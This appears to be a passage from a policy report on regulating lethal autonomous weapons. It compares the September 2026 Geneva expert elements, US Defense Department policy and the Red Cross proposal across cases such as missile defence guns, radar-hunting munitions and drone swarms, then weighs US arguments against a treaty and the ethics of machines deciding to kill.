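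On September 3, with two days left, in den Bosch deleted the paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful LAWS. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. The American delegate thought the draft dealt well with the need for both prohibitions and regulation, and described the remaining work as a technical exercise in stating the law accurately.

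The experts adopted their report overnight on September 4–5, after further cuts. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It also replaced references to international law with international humanitarian law alone, which leaves out human rights law.

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but does not say which government sought each cut. The following week, Austria complained at a preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had brought last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said at the same meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control.

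The cuts to the rules on design, development and manufacture may matter most. The December draft would have required states to consider its rules when designing a weapon, and would have barred them from building or exporting one that nobody could use lawfully. The September elements focused on use. Other law, such as the duty to review new weapons, still restrains the earlier stages, but it does not bind every state in the same way. Losing the predictability requirement may matter less in practice, because the ban on using weapons with unforeseeable effects appears to have survived.

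The description of the weapons fared better. In den Bosch said shortly before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, that the description depends on what a system can do. The experts had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function, he said, but had not adopted them. By that test, the Altius drone would count as a LAWS if it can carry out attacks by itself, even if its operators approve every strike.

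He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which is used to identify systems that the description does not cover. It means a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation, rather than a category within which the system chooses. The Pentagon draws almost the same line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

Even so, governments can read the September elements as adding nothing to existing law. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" reflects only the obligations each state already has. It also stated that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. The ICRC had described even the stronger July draft as enough to start negotiations but not enough for a treaty. In its view, a treaty would also need the ban on targeting people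 and the restriction to military objectives by nature.

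## Which weapons would each approach stop?

American policy, the elements adopted in Geneva in September 2026 and the Red Cross proposal treat some weapons alike and others very differently. Applying all three to the same cases is the easiest way to find the differences.

The main US text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), though the update that the White House ordered in June 2026 could change which weapons it would stop. The September elements are not binding, so the question is what they would rule out if governments followed them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that they affirm the need for human control and judgment, and that they restrict systems that cannot comply with the law.

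The ordinary law of war also applies to every wartime case, so a commander who deliberately sends any of these weapons against civilians commits a war crime under all three approaches.

### Guns that shoot down missiles

The Phalanx gun is the simplest case. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a sailor normally controls the gun directly, but switches on an automatic mode if more missiles or aircraft approach than one person can track. The US Navy has deployed the gun since 1980 and recently used it in the Red Sea against missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. According to Horowitz, people exercise judgment both when the command decides to use the gun and when the operator decides to switch modes.

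All three approaches permit a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. The Pentagon exempts it from senior review. The September elements require the crew to be able to anticipate and limit the gun's effects, which is fairly easy over open water. The ICRC's approach permits the gun because its targets are missiles and a sailor can stop it.

Defending a base on land is a slightly harder case. The United States cites the Patriot air-defence system as another long-accepted example, and the Pentagon's exemption covers a battery some distance from the base it defends. The ICRC, however, wants to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians. A strict version of that rule could prohibit a battery on the edge of a city, where a government under missile attack might most want one. Negotiators would probably have to write an exception for missile defence.

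The American exemptions from senior approval are narrow. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn gave Breaking Defense the example of a robot dog with a cannon. Since 2023, the Army has been able to let such a robot shoot at an attacking drone, under supervision, without senior officials' approval. The Army would need that approval if the robot could also shoot at soldiers who came to capture it.

### A munition that hunts radars

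Israel's Harpy flies over an area until it senses an enemy radar and then dives into it. Under American policy the Harpy is an autonomous weapon meant for attack, so it would need both senior reviews. It would need neither if the commander sent it against one radar battery that scouts had already located.

It isn't clear how demanding the reviews would be for a weapon like this. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the process. That evidence is old, but it means that at least the directive's first seven years produced no decided cases to learn from. Horowitz describes the reviews as a simple checklist based on existing rules.

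The September elements would also cover the Harpy, because it chooses its own target, but armies could still use it where they can anticipate and limit its effects.

The ICRC accepts military radars as targets, but its other conditions are harder to meet. A radar parked beside an apartment block is still a military objective by nature, but a munition that senses only radar signals cannot detect the people living next door. The ICRC also wants a supervisor who can intervene, and a Harpy operating on its own has none. The ICRC's rules would therefore allow a supervised radar-seeking munition over empty desert, but probably not the original Harpy over a town.

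The same reasoning extends to larger weapons. Horowitz imagines an uncrewed jet that a commander authorises to find and shoot down enemy bombers. He thinks an autonomous tank would be much harder to build and test, because it could meet so many different situations and targets. His rule of thumb is that autonomy works best where the battlefield is "cleaner". The ICRC prefers targets that are military objects in places without civilians for much the same reason, but it would make this a legal requirement.

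### A drone that loses its radio link

Suppose a pilot steers a small drone towards an enemy truck and marks the truck on his screen. Jamming then cuts the radio link, and the drone follows the truck's image by itself until it hits. This function has become valuable in the war in Ukraine because jamming can defeat drones that need a pilot until impact.

The Pentagon calls this "terminal guidance" and counts the drone as semi-autonomous because a person selected the truck, so it needs no senior review. The Pentagon used to require that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle be unable to choose new targets after losing contact with its operator. The 2023 directive omits this rule, but a drone meant to choose new targets would now count as autonomous and generally need review.

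The drone also seems to fall outside the September elements, which describe weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, because the pilot identified and selected the target. The ICRC's main worry, that the user does not know which object the weapon will strike, hardly applies either. A bus could still pull up beside the truck in the last few seconds, when nobody can call off the attack, but that can also happen while an artillery shell is in the air.

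If the pilot marks a soldier instead, the answers stay the same at first. The ICRC's proposed ban covers autonomous weapons that target people, but here a person chose the target. However, the soldier may surrender after the link is lost, and a drone that only follows his image will hit him anyway. The pilot has to consider that risk before committing the drone.

The software may lose the soldier if he jumps into a trench with four others. A drone that then breaks off the attack remains semi-autonomous. One programmed to attack the nearest human shape instead would be selecting a person from a stored profile. For that drone, American policy would require senior review, the September elements would cover it, and the ICRC would ban it. If the drone attacked the nearest truck in the same way, the ICRC would limit its use but not ban it.

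### A swarm that attacks anyone armed

The three approaches differ most over a case in which a commander releases fifty drones over a valley with instructions to attack anybody who carries a weapon. The nearest reported precedent is the disputed use of the Kargu-2 against retreating fighters in Libya.

Carrying a weapon does not make someone a lawful target. The swarm might meet a farmer with a hunting rifle, a police officer, or a wounded fighter who still has his gun. Horowitz accepts that it is easier to imagine proving that autonomous weapons are effective against ships or planes than against individual humans. He thinks this would be harder still for a weapon that judged whether someone was a combatant. Pentagon officials might therefore refuse a swarm like this for years. But the directive does not forbid it, so they could approve it if they found the test results convincing.

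The draft articles that the United States and its allies submitted in Geneva might allow such a weapon. Under the articles, a commander may lawfully intend an autonomous weapon either to strike military objectives or to operate within a location that is itself a military objective, to deny the enemy access. A mountain pass might qualify as such a location. A swarm guarding the pass would work rather like a minefield, although the commander would still have to take precautions for any civilians walking through.

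Whether the September elements would allow the swarm depends on whether the commander can anticipate and limit its effects in that setting. He almost certainly could not in a village, but a government could argue that he can over a trench line that civilians fled months ago. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 contained a restriction to "military objects", which the chair later dropped. Because soldiers are not objects, that restriction might have ruled out the swarm in both places.

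The ICRC would prohibit the swarm both in the village and at the trench line, partly because of the rule against "no quarter", which forbids fighting in a way that leaves no survivors. A swarm that cannot recognise surrender could break that rule even if every person in the valley was a soldier.

### Software that lists people to strike

In the sixth case, a program searches phone records and drone footage to list suspected fighters. An officer approves each name, and pilots then strike with ordinary bombs. Whether approving names gives the officer real control is a separate question.

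The American directive probably does not cover a program that only sends out names. If the Army built the program into a weapon, the directive would apply but would restrict it little. The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets, alert an operator to them and help decide which selected ones to strike first. Such a weapon needs no senior review as long as the operator still decides which targets to select. The department's AI principles and the law of war would still apply.

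The September elements do not seem to cover the program either, because an officer intervenes before each strike. Their description includes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology, so software that passed targets straight to a gun could count as part of an autonomous weapon, but a single human approval is enough to exclude it. The ICRC's rules also do not cover the program.

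This is odd because a program that proposes thousands of people as targets could affect far more people than a single drone that finds its own target. The CSIS proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon system would close only part of this gap.

### A machine that launches nuclear weapons

The directive on autonomous weapons may not prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war. Planners could assign every missile its target in advance and leave only the timing of the launch to a computer. The Department of Defense lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform, as long as people select the targets. The launch computer might therefore count as semi-autonomous and be exempt from senior review.

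The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" on decisions to use nuclear weapons, which rules out a machine that launches them on its own. This commitment is only policy, so a later administration could replace it without asking Congress.

The Geneva elements were written for a convention on conventional weapons, and the ICRC submitted its additions to the same talks, so neither is likely to apply to nuclear launch. Even if they did, a computer that controlled only the timing of a launch might not meet a description that also requires the machine to select the target.

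### Police and borders

The American directive covers the whole Defense Department, in peacetime as well as war. Soldiers would need senior approval to install an automatic gun at a border fence if it could select people by itself. The directive would not apply to an identical gun belonging to the Border Patrol or a city police force, though their use of force would still have to comply with the Constitution and other domestic law.

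The September elements concern armed conflict. Of the cases here, the last-minute decision to leave out human rights law probably matters most for policing.

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly to keep them away from the police. The ban would apply "in all circumstances" and cover development as well as use. If governments could not develop the weapons, police forces would have nobody to buy them from. But the ban would be part of a treaty on armed conflict, and lawyers might dispute whether it covers a gun that a company designed purely for policing.

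### The answers side by side

"Allowed" in the table means an approach adds no requirements beyond the ordinary testing rules and the law of war. "Allowed with conditions" means it adds approvals or limits. Other law may still restrict a weapon that an approach does not cover.

| Case | US policy | September 2026 elements | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic missile defence | Allowed | Allowed with conditions | Allowed with conditions |
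| 2. Munition that hunts radars | Allowed with conditions: two senior reviews | Allowed with conditions | Allowed with conditions: supervision, no civilians nearby |
| 3. Jammed drone, vehicle chosen by pilot | Allowed | Not covered | Not covered |
| 4. Jammed drone, soldier chosen by pilot | Allowed | Not covered | Not covered, but prohibited if the drone can choose another person |
| 5. Swarm that attacks anyone armed | Allowed with conditions: two senior reviews | Unclear: depends on the setting | Prohibited |
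| 6. Software that lists people, with human approval | Not covered, or allowed if part of a weapon | Not covered | Not covered |
| 7. Machine that decides on nuclear launch | Prohibited by the 2022 posture review | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| 8. Police or border use outside war | Not covered, except for the Defense Department | Not covered | Unclear |

The swarm is the only weapon here that the ICRC would clearly prohibit and American policy could permit. So the United States could accept a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and still keep the Phalanx, drones with terminal guidance and, under tighter limits, a radar hunter. But it could not build something like the swarm later.

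American policy already exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review, but never those that target people. The disagreement is over whether the reviewing officials should ever be allowed to approve weapons that do.

The gaps have two main causes. First, all three approaches define an autonomous weapon by what it does without a person, so they don't cover the software in the sixth case once an officer approves each name. Second, the Geneva talks cover only armed conflict and the Pentagon can regulate only itself, which leaves most police use to other law. A treaty on the Red Cross model would do little about the first gap and might not close the second.

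### How an update can change the category

The drone that chases a truck can move between categories without changes to its airframe, camera or warhead. A first version might break off and crash in an empty field if it loses sight of the truck. That version would be semi-autonomous, and neither the September elements nor the ICRC's rules would cover it.

Engineers then send out an update that makes a drone search for another truck of the same model if it loses its target truck. The update changes what the Department of Defense calls the "state transition matrix", a table of which operating states can follow which. "Target lost" used to lead only to "abort" and can now lead to "search". That new entry makes the drone autonomous, so it needs two senior reviews and perhaps new operational testing. It also now falls under the Geneva elements and the ICRC's limits.

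A second update adds the human figure to the drone's stored target profiles. American officials would have to review the drone again, because its intended targets have changed. The ICRC's proposed rules would ban this version. An inspector who took apart all three versions might find the same hardware in each.

This happens because the rules depend on who selects the target, and in a modern drone software largely determines that. The definitions therefore don't go out of date with each new sensor or engine, but an army can change a weapon's category faster than officials can review it. The Pentagon requires that engineers be able to reprogram these weapons quickly, which is sensible for correcting faults but also makes it easier to add new kinds of target.

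A long series of small updates might never count as the substantial change that triggers a new American review, even if together they altered what the drone attacks. The Geneva chair, Robert in den Bosch, had a similar problem with his own draft. He told delegates on September 3 that he had switched to the word "material" because terms like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the United Nations transcript, but "material" does not seem much clearer.

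A company could also sell the first version of the drone abroad, and the buyer could write the other two updates itself. Armenia told the same meeting that it would have welcomed language on transfers and on the risk that weapons end up with someone else. The paragraph on transfers that in den Bosch had just deleted would not have stopped the sale, because it covered only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The ICRC's ban would forbid the buyer to use the last version against people if the buyer had joined the treaty.

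## Why does the United States say no ban is needed?

The United States set out its latest case against a treaty in the working paper of November 4, 2026, twelve days before the review conference opened in Geneva, but most of the arguments are much older. According to Edwards, American officials argue that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, that nobody has shown them to be inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious, and that autonomy can make civilians safer. They add that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate law for the countries that joined it.

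### From 2017 to 2026

In November 2017, during Donald Trump's first term, the Department of Defense described the law of war as a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. In a companion paper, the United States said it would be "premature and counterproductive" to draft a definition with a ban in mind, and worried about stirring up fears from science fiction. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a 2020 statement to the talks, American diplomats still referred to a briefing paper from November 2017, *Why the U.S. Delegation Does Not Support a Ban on LAWS*.

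The United States expanded on this argument in two more papers. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) gives examples of autonomy that might protect civilians, and *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) explains how armies could apply the existing rules.

The Biden administration kept the position but offered more in place of a treaty. In December 2021 the American official Josh Dorosin rejected a binding instrument and proposed a non-binding code of conduct, as AFP reported in *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). The United States and its allies followed with principles and good practices in 2022 and the draft articles in 2023. When the State Department said in March 2023 that it was not the right time for a treaty, Breaking Defense (2023) noted that American officials and experts often worried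 about subtler dangers than killer robots, such as an algorithm mistaking a hospital for a military base and a person then ordering the strike. A ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent that, whereas the political declaration the United States had just launched covers every military use of AI.

Saying that it is "not the right time" for a ban leaves open the possibility of one later. In its 2024 submission to the UN, the United States proposed that the experts first clarify how existing law applies and then identify any legal gaps "that need to be addressed". The second Trump administration has left less room for a ban. The United States voted for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but voted against one in 2025. At the preparatory meeting of September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties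 to the Convention*, the American delegate asked for a multi-year mandate without saying whether the result should be binding. By November, the United States wanted five years of work on a text that would be non-binding from the start.

Three administrations have agreed that existing law is adequate, that a ban would be a mistake and that the consensus forum in Geneva is the right place to discuss autonomous weapons. They have differed mainly over whether a treaty might be worth considering one day.

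### "Existing law already covers every weapon"

The United States holds that the law of war governs all weapons, including those not yet invented, and therefore already contains the prohibitions and limits states need. A commander who releases a swarm of drones over a village, expecting it to kill far more civilians than the military gain could justify, breaks the rule on proportionality whether or not any treaty mentions swarms. The rule binds the commander, so the drones don't have to be able to assess proportionality.

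Hardly any government in Geneva disputes that existing law covers autonomous weapons. But states have often added specific rules for weapons that general law already covered. The Hague Regulations of 1907 prohibited poison. Armies still used gas in the First World War, and in 1925 governments agreed to ban its use explicitly. Blinding lasers are a stronger example, because competent lawyers could not agree on how the general rule against unnecessary suffering applied to them. The rule was almost ninety years old when US Army lawyers concluded in a 1988 memorandum that soldiers could lawfully use lasers against enemy troops, even though the beams might blind them. In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the United States joined that ban in 2009.

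Defenders of the American position answer that gas and blinding lasers had distinctive effects on the body. Autonomy is a way of operating many different weapons, and a shell fragment does the same damage whether a person or a machine chose the target. The law professor Rebecca Crootof argued in 2015 that the laser ban is a poor precedent for this and other reasons.

The difference is real, but it doesn't show that states regulate weapons only by their effects. A buried landmine kills by blast and fragments, much as an artillery shell does, but states wrote special rules for mines largely because the victim sets them off, often long after the soldiers who laid them have left. The United States joined one set of those rules, a CCW protocol, in 1999. As with mines, the target of an autonomous weapon triggers the attack. Austria made a broader argument in 2025, when the American delegation wanted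 the text to use only concepts from existing law. According to Reaching Critical Will, Austria replied that new technology can require new concepts and that CCW states had introduced them before.

In that exchange the United States objected to what it called a "subjective approach" that would vary with each state and its policies. The objection is reasonable, but the Pentagon's own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is subjective in the same way.

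American papers also contain some of the best evidence that existing law has gaps. The Department of Defense acknowledged in 2017 that the law of war does not, as such, require rigorous testing. It added that a malfunction is not a violation even if it kills civilians, and that there is no "simple answer" to how much care an army must take. Suppose one army tests a drone for two years and another tests a similar drone for a week. If both drones mistake a school bus for a troop carrier, the second army has clearly behaved worse, but a lawyer might struggle to name the rule it broke. The best candidate is probably the duty to take feasible precautions. The Pentagon's directive would require the longer testing, but it binds only the Pentagon.

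In 2024 the United States called these weapons "fundamentally different from other weapons", because people can rely on them to select and engage targets. At the September 2026 meeting its delegate said two questions needed more time: how existing rules apply to the weapons, and when states should review modifications to them. Human Rights Watch (2021) argued that such disagreement is itself a reason to clarify the law.

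The argument shows that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons, though supporters of a treaty sometimes talk as if no law did. But the rules may still not be clear enough, and the United States can hardly claim that they are while asking for five more years to explain them. Its stronger argument is that governments can add the missing detail without a treaty, but that depends on how well non-binding rules work.

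### "Nobody has shown that they are inherently unlawful"

The CCW exists to restrict weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. In the November paper, the United States argued that nobody has established that either is true of autonomous weapons as such, and concluded that nobody has established a need for new prohibitions.

The word "inherently" makes the Pentagon's legal review narrow. Few weapons fail it, because the lawyers look only for some lawful use, particularly the one the armed forces intend. They leave most questions about targeting until a commander knows the facts of a particular operation.

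To support its premise, the United States cites decades of practice with the Aegis and Patriot systems. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.’s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons* adds the Brimstone anti-armour missile and the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun. Of these examples, only the sentry gun targets people, and accounts have long conflicted over whether it can fire without a soldier's approval. The others attack missiles, aircraft or vehicles, so they are good evidence about weapons of that kind but weak evidence about weapons that target people.

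This argument succeeds against a ban on all autonomous weapons. Most supporters of a treaty would let navies keep the Phalanx, so they accept that autonomy is not unlawful in itself. But the two-tier approach also includes limits on lawful weapons, and the CCW has contained such limits from the beginning. Its protocol on incendiary weapons forbids armies to drop them from aircraft onto a military target inside a concentration of civilians, though the same bombs can be lawful against the same kind of target in open country. Negotiators restricted where armies could drop incendiary bombs without having to prove that the bombs were inherently indiscriminate.

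The argument also does not address objections unrelated to injuries or accuracy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counted about 165 non-governmental organisations calling for a pre-emptive ban on ethical grounds, including a perceived lack of accountability. On accountability, at least, the United States replies that a state remains responsible for whatever its armed forces do with these weapons and that individuals remain responsible for their own decisions. It adds that automatic logs could make investigations easier. Logs would help to establish what happened, but they would not settle whether a commander who trusted the machine in good faith had done anything wrong.

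### "Autonomy can protect civilians"

If autonomous functions can make attacks more precise, a treaty that discourages them may lead to more civilian deaths. The United States warned in 2024 that new restrictions could favour existing "dumb" weapons over a new generation of "smart" ones. It went further in the November paper, arguing that hampering "responsible innovation" would be contrary to the humanitarian purposes of the CCW.

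The Department of Defense gave several examples in 2017. Some munitions disarm or destroy themselves after a battle, so that a farmer doesn't step on them years later. Automatic defences shoot down incoming rockets, which gives a commander time to plan a careful response instead of immediately shelling the launch site. A smart grenade launcher can reach a fighter behind a wall, so soldiers might not need to destroy the building with artillery.

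There is little evidence on whether weapons that choose their own targets spare civilians. Even if they do, these examples aren't reasons to reject the treaties that most governments have in mind. A two-tier treaty would permit self-destructing munitions and rocket defences. It might not cover the grenade launcher at all, because a soldier aims it.

The example of self-destructing munitions supports the case for binding law, because binding law helped spread that humanitarian technology. The CCW's mine protocol requires anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance to destroy or deactivate themselves. The United States, by contrast, has been careful not to present the use of such technology as a duty. The 2017 paper says that nothing in it should be read as "necessarily requiring" states to use smart weapons where they have them.

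A stronger version of the argument concerns future technology. In its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), CNAS objected to bans based on the current state of technology and asked whether the sensors that might let a self-driving car avoid pedestrians could also help a weapon avoid civilians. If they could, a permanent ban on weapons that target people might one day prohibit a machine that told fighters from civilians better than a frightened young soldier does. Negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring states to revisit the ban after, say, ten years, but they could not remove it, because changes would need consensus and any party that liked the ban could block them. How much this possibility should count depends on how likely such a machine seems, and on whether one thinks its accuracy would answer the other objections, such as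 its value to a police state.

Russia, too, told the September meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages for humanitarian law, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia's claim doesn't make the American argument wrong, but it does show how easily a government can use that argument without committing to any particular standard of testing or restraint.

### "Non-binding rules are faster"

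A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong and owes the other parties a remedy, and it can't withdraw at will. A party leaving the CCW, for example, must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the war is over. A government that breaks a political commitment risks only criticism and a loss of trust.

The United States argues that a non-binding text would be more useful than a binding ban because technology and military practice change quickly, and governments can adopt and revise a non-binding text without waiting for parliaments to ratify it.

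Good evidence supports the premise. The United States revised its political declaration on military AI nine months after launching it, but took about fourteen years to join the ban on blinding lasers, a short protocol about a weapon it had no plans to use.

But the same flexibility lets governments remove commitments, as the United States did when it dropped the one on nuclear weapons from the revised declaration. Critics worry more that governments will loosen non-binding rules whenever a new weapon looks attractive than that binding rules will fall behind the technology.

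It's also unclear that the core rules would need frequent revision. The United States wanted the description of the weapons to remain valid as new algorithms appeared, and in September it praised the experts' version as flexible and clear. If the description will last, a rule against autonomous weapons that target people could last as well. The American argument is much more persuasive for technical matters that change, such as test methods. Governments could put the lasting rules in a treaty and the technical guidance in a document that they revise every year or two. Switzerland told the September meeting that it was open to combining the two forms, although its objective remains a binding instrument.

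After twelve years of talks, the American proposal of November would continue the work until about 2031 to produce a non-binding text. Diplomats negotiated the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines in little more than a year, though without the agreement of the United States, Russia or China. The delay seems to come from seeking consensus among rivals, which a non-binding text also needs if it goes through the CCW.

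### "A treaty would split the law"

The last U.S. argument from November is that a new treaty would apply only to states that ratify it, creating separate legal regimes for parties and non-parties. The United States prefers a common understanding of the law that already binds everyone.

Different rules among allies could complicate a joint operation. Suppose Germany has joined a treaty on the Red Cross model and the United States has not. An American unit wants to guard a mountain pass with a swarm of drones that may attack people. Because the two countries follow different rules, a German officer on the same staff must decide whether he can help plan the operation, supply the intelligence or refuel the aircraft that drops the drones.

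But allied armies already manage to work together under different treaties. Most American allies have ratified Additional Protocol I, and many have joined the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, while the United States is not a party to any of the three. The cluster munitions treaty has an article on joint operations with countries that haven't joined it. The CCW lets each member choose among its protocols, as long as it accepts at least two. If separate regimes were a decisive objection to a ban, they would also count against the CCW, which the United States wants to keep at the centre of the talks.

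A non-binding text would not guarantee a single standard either. China and Russia have not endorsed the American declaration, and governments that endorse the same text can interpret it very differently. Austria told the September meeting that the lack of legal clarity risks "a myriad of national approaches", which is the same objection that the United States raises to a ban. Minor (2025), in *Code and Conflict*, argues that legal rules would reduce risks and better protect civilians even if some states did not join.

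Singapore offered a better version of the objection. Its delegate called a binding instrument the gold standard but said that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons did not join. This is a serious practical concern, even for someone who favors a treaty in principle. But the United States has some of the most capable weapons, and it can't fairly cite its own refusal as the reason a treaty wouldn't work. It can cite Russia's refusal, but whether the United States should accept limits that Russia rejects is a question more about rivals and cheating than about the form of the law.

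### Anderson and Waxman

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman gave the fullest scholarly defence of this position in two essays, *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) and the longer *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). Waxman had earlier worked on national security in the George W. Bush administration.

Anderson and Waxman expect armies to automate killing gradually. Armies will automate a drone's flight, then its sensors, then its defences against incoming fire, and each step will seem a modest improvement on the one before. As combat speeds up, human operators will slow the system down, and they will supervise more and decide less. Anderson and Waxman infer that a ban would have no natural place to draw the line, and that the states with the most to gain from these weapons would be the least likely to join or comply.

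They then take up four objections:

- **Machines will never be able to apply the law.** They reply that nobody knows how far the technology will go, and that the law should judge each weapon by what it can do in a given setting. A weapon for use against submarines needs far less discrimination than one for a city.
- **It is wrong in itself to remove a human from the decision to kill.** They doubt that this principle would survive if machines came to make fewer mistakes than soldiers, and they expect people's intuitions to shift as they trust machines with driving and surgery.
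- **Nobody could be held accountable.** They think this objection puts too much weight on criminal trials of individuals, since the law of war also works through the responsibility of states and armies.
- **Leaders will start more wars if their own soldiers are safe.** They point out that any technology that protects soldiers has this effect. To withhold protection for that reason would be to use the soldiers as hostages for their leaders' good behaviour.

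Even without a ban, they wanted the United States to work out standards for designing, testing and using the weapons, publish them, and persuade allies to adopt them, so that shared practice could gradually become the norm. Otherwise, they warned, people who wanted either an unworkable ban or hardly any limits would set the expectations.

Other lawyers developed parts of the case. Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that critics were confusing whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether someone has used it unlawfully. The Pentagon drew the same distinction in its 2017 paper. Anderson and Waxman wrote again in 2014, with Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, about adapting the law of armed conflict to autonomous weapons. In 2020 Charles Trumbull, who had worked as a State Department lawyer, argued that existing law could regulate these weapons.

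Some of the 2012 argument has held up very well. Autonomy arrived in small steps, as the drones in Ukraine that follow a target through jamming suggest, and a software update can now move a weapon across a legal boundary. The claim that nobody could define autonomous weapons looks weaker, because in September 2026 the Geneva experts, including the Americans and the Russians, agreed on a description of them. The description leaves some borderline cases unclear, as most legal categories do, and a rule against target profiles that represent people would be easier to state than a general rule about autonomy.

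Anderson and Waxman's critics also point out a problem with the gradual approach. If norms grow out of practice, the armies that build the most weapons have the most influence over the norms, and no one ever has to ask whether the next small step goes too far, a question that a treaty negotiation forces governments to consider.

Anderson and Waxman saw part of this problem. They argued that the United States would have to resist its habit of secrecy, because other governments can't follow a standard they can't see in operation. Washington has published its directive and its draft articles, and in September it proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to these weapons. But the Pentagon says little about its senior reviews, so allies can copy the rules without learning much about how to apply them.

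## Must a human make every decision to kill?

Some philosophers and human rights lawyers think that only a human being may decide to take a human life, and some of them believe the law of war already requires this. Anderson and Waxman expected people to stop objecting to machines that kill once the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, but this objection has little to do with mistakes.

A "human decision" could mean choosing a target or choosing to begin an attack. A rifleman who aims at one man chooses a target. An officer who orders a barrage on a trench line begins an attack without knowing who will die in it, and so does a commander who releases a swarm of drones over a valley. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, noted in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) that people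 would at least stay in the "wider loop", because they would program a weapon's goals and choose when to activate it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots argued in *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) that this is not enough, because no person in the wider loop decides to use force, or whom to use it against.

### A machine cannot value the life it takes

Heyns was willing to assume that autonomous weapons could obey the law of war and would save lives on average. He still asked whether it was inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill, and wrote that if it was, no amount of technical competence could justify using them. His argument rests on the belief that whoever decides to use lethal force must deliberate and bear the moral burden of each death. A machine can do neither, because it has no morality and cannot die. According to UN News' *UN human rights expert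 urges global pause in creation of robots*, Heyns told the Human Rights Council that taking any life deserves "as a minimum some deliberation".

This objection applies to killing enemy soldiers as well as civilians, so sensors that better tell them apart would not resolve it. Human Rights Watch adds that autonomous weapons would dehumanise their targets, because algorithms reduce people to data points.

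The philosopher Peter Asaro turned the moral claim into a legal one. According to Heyns, Asaro argues that humanitarian law implicitly requires a human to decide whether to use lethal force, and that nobody may delegate this decision to an automated process. On this view, any death without such a decision is arbitrary, and human rights law forbids arbitrary killing. Asaro compares this with a criminal trial, where a defendant would be entitled to a human who could ask whether the rule fitted the case, even if a computer convicted fewer innocent people than judges do. Kahn (2022) calls this position "Prohibitionism" and quotes Asaro's conclusion that we "cannot accept" an automated system making the decision to kill.

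The legal texts support Asaro's position only modestly. Heyns cites a Hague Convention rule that combatants must be "commanded by a person", and the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that appeals to "the principle of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". But a commander who launches a drone and lets it find its own targets is still a person in command, and no treaty explicitly requires a human to choose each target.

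The usual reply is that ordinary weapons do not value life either. An artillery shell kills whoever is underneath it, and the gunner may never learn who that was. Michael Horowitz argued in 2016 that the existing ways of dying in war are hardly more dignified than being killed by an autonomous weapon. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, objected that using autonomous weapons fails to show respect for enemy soldiers. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves answered in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the supposed difference from accepted weapons is "illusory". Sharkey (2018), a critic of autonomous weapons, concedes that other weapons compromise dignity too and advises her fellow critics not to rely on the dignity argument alone.

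Mines are a poor example for defenders of autonomous weapons, since most states have banned anti-personnel mines, and Heyns counts the lack of a human decision to kill among the reasons. Artillery is a much better example. An officer who shells a trench line has judged that whoever is in it may be killed, and a commander who sends a swarm of drones into the same trench has made the same judgment. It is hard to see why being killed by a drone is a greater insult to a soldier there than being killed by a shell. The comparison weakens as the swarm covers a larger area for longer. If it searches a valley until dark, its commander has not judged whether the people it finds may be killed, and software selects which of them to attack.

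Heyns also worried about losing the mercy that soldiers sometimes show beyond what the law demands, which the artillery comparison does not address. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell declined to shoot an enemy who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. The shot would have been lawful, so a machine built to meet the legal minimum would have fired.

In *Crimes of dispassion*, Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue that autonomous killing dehumanises the people who use the weapons as well as their targets, because it makes violence routine and lets the users feel that someone else has authorised it. This is partly a prediction about behaviour, so evidence could disprove it, unlike a claim about dignity.

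### Who would answer for an unlawful killing?

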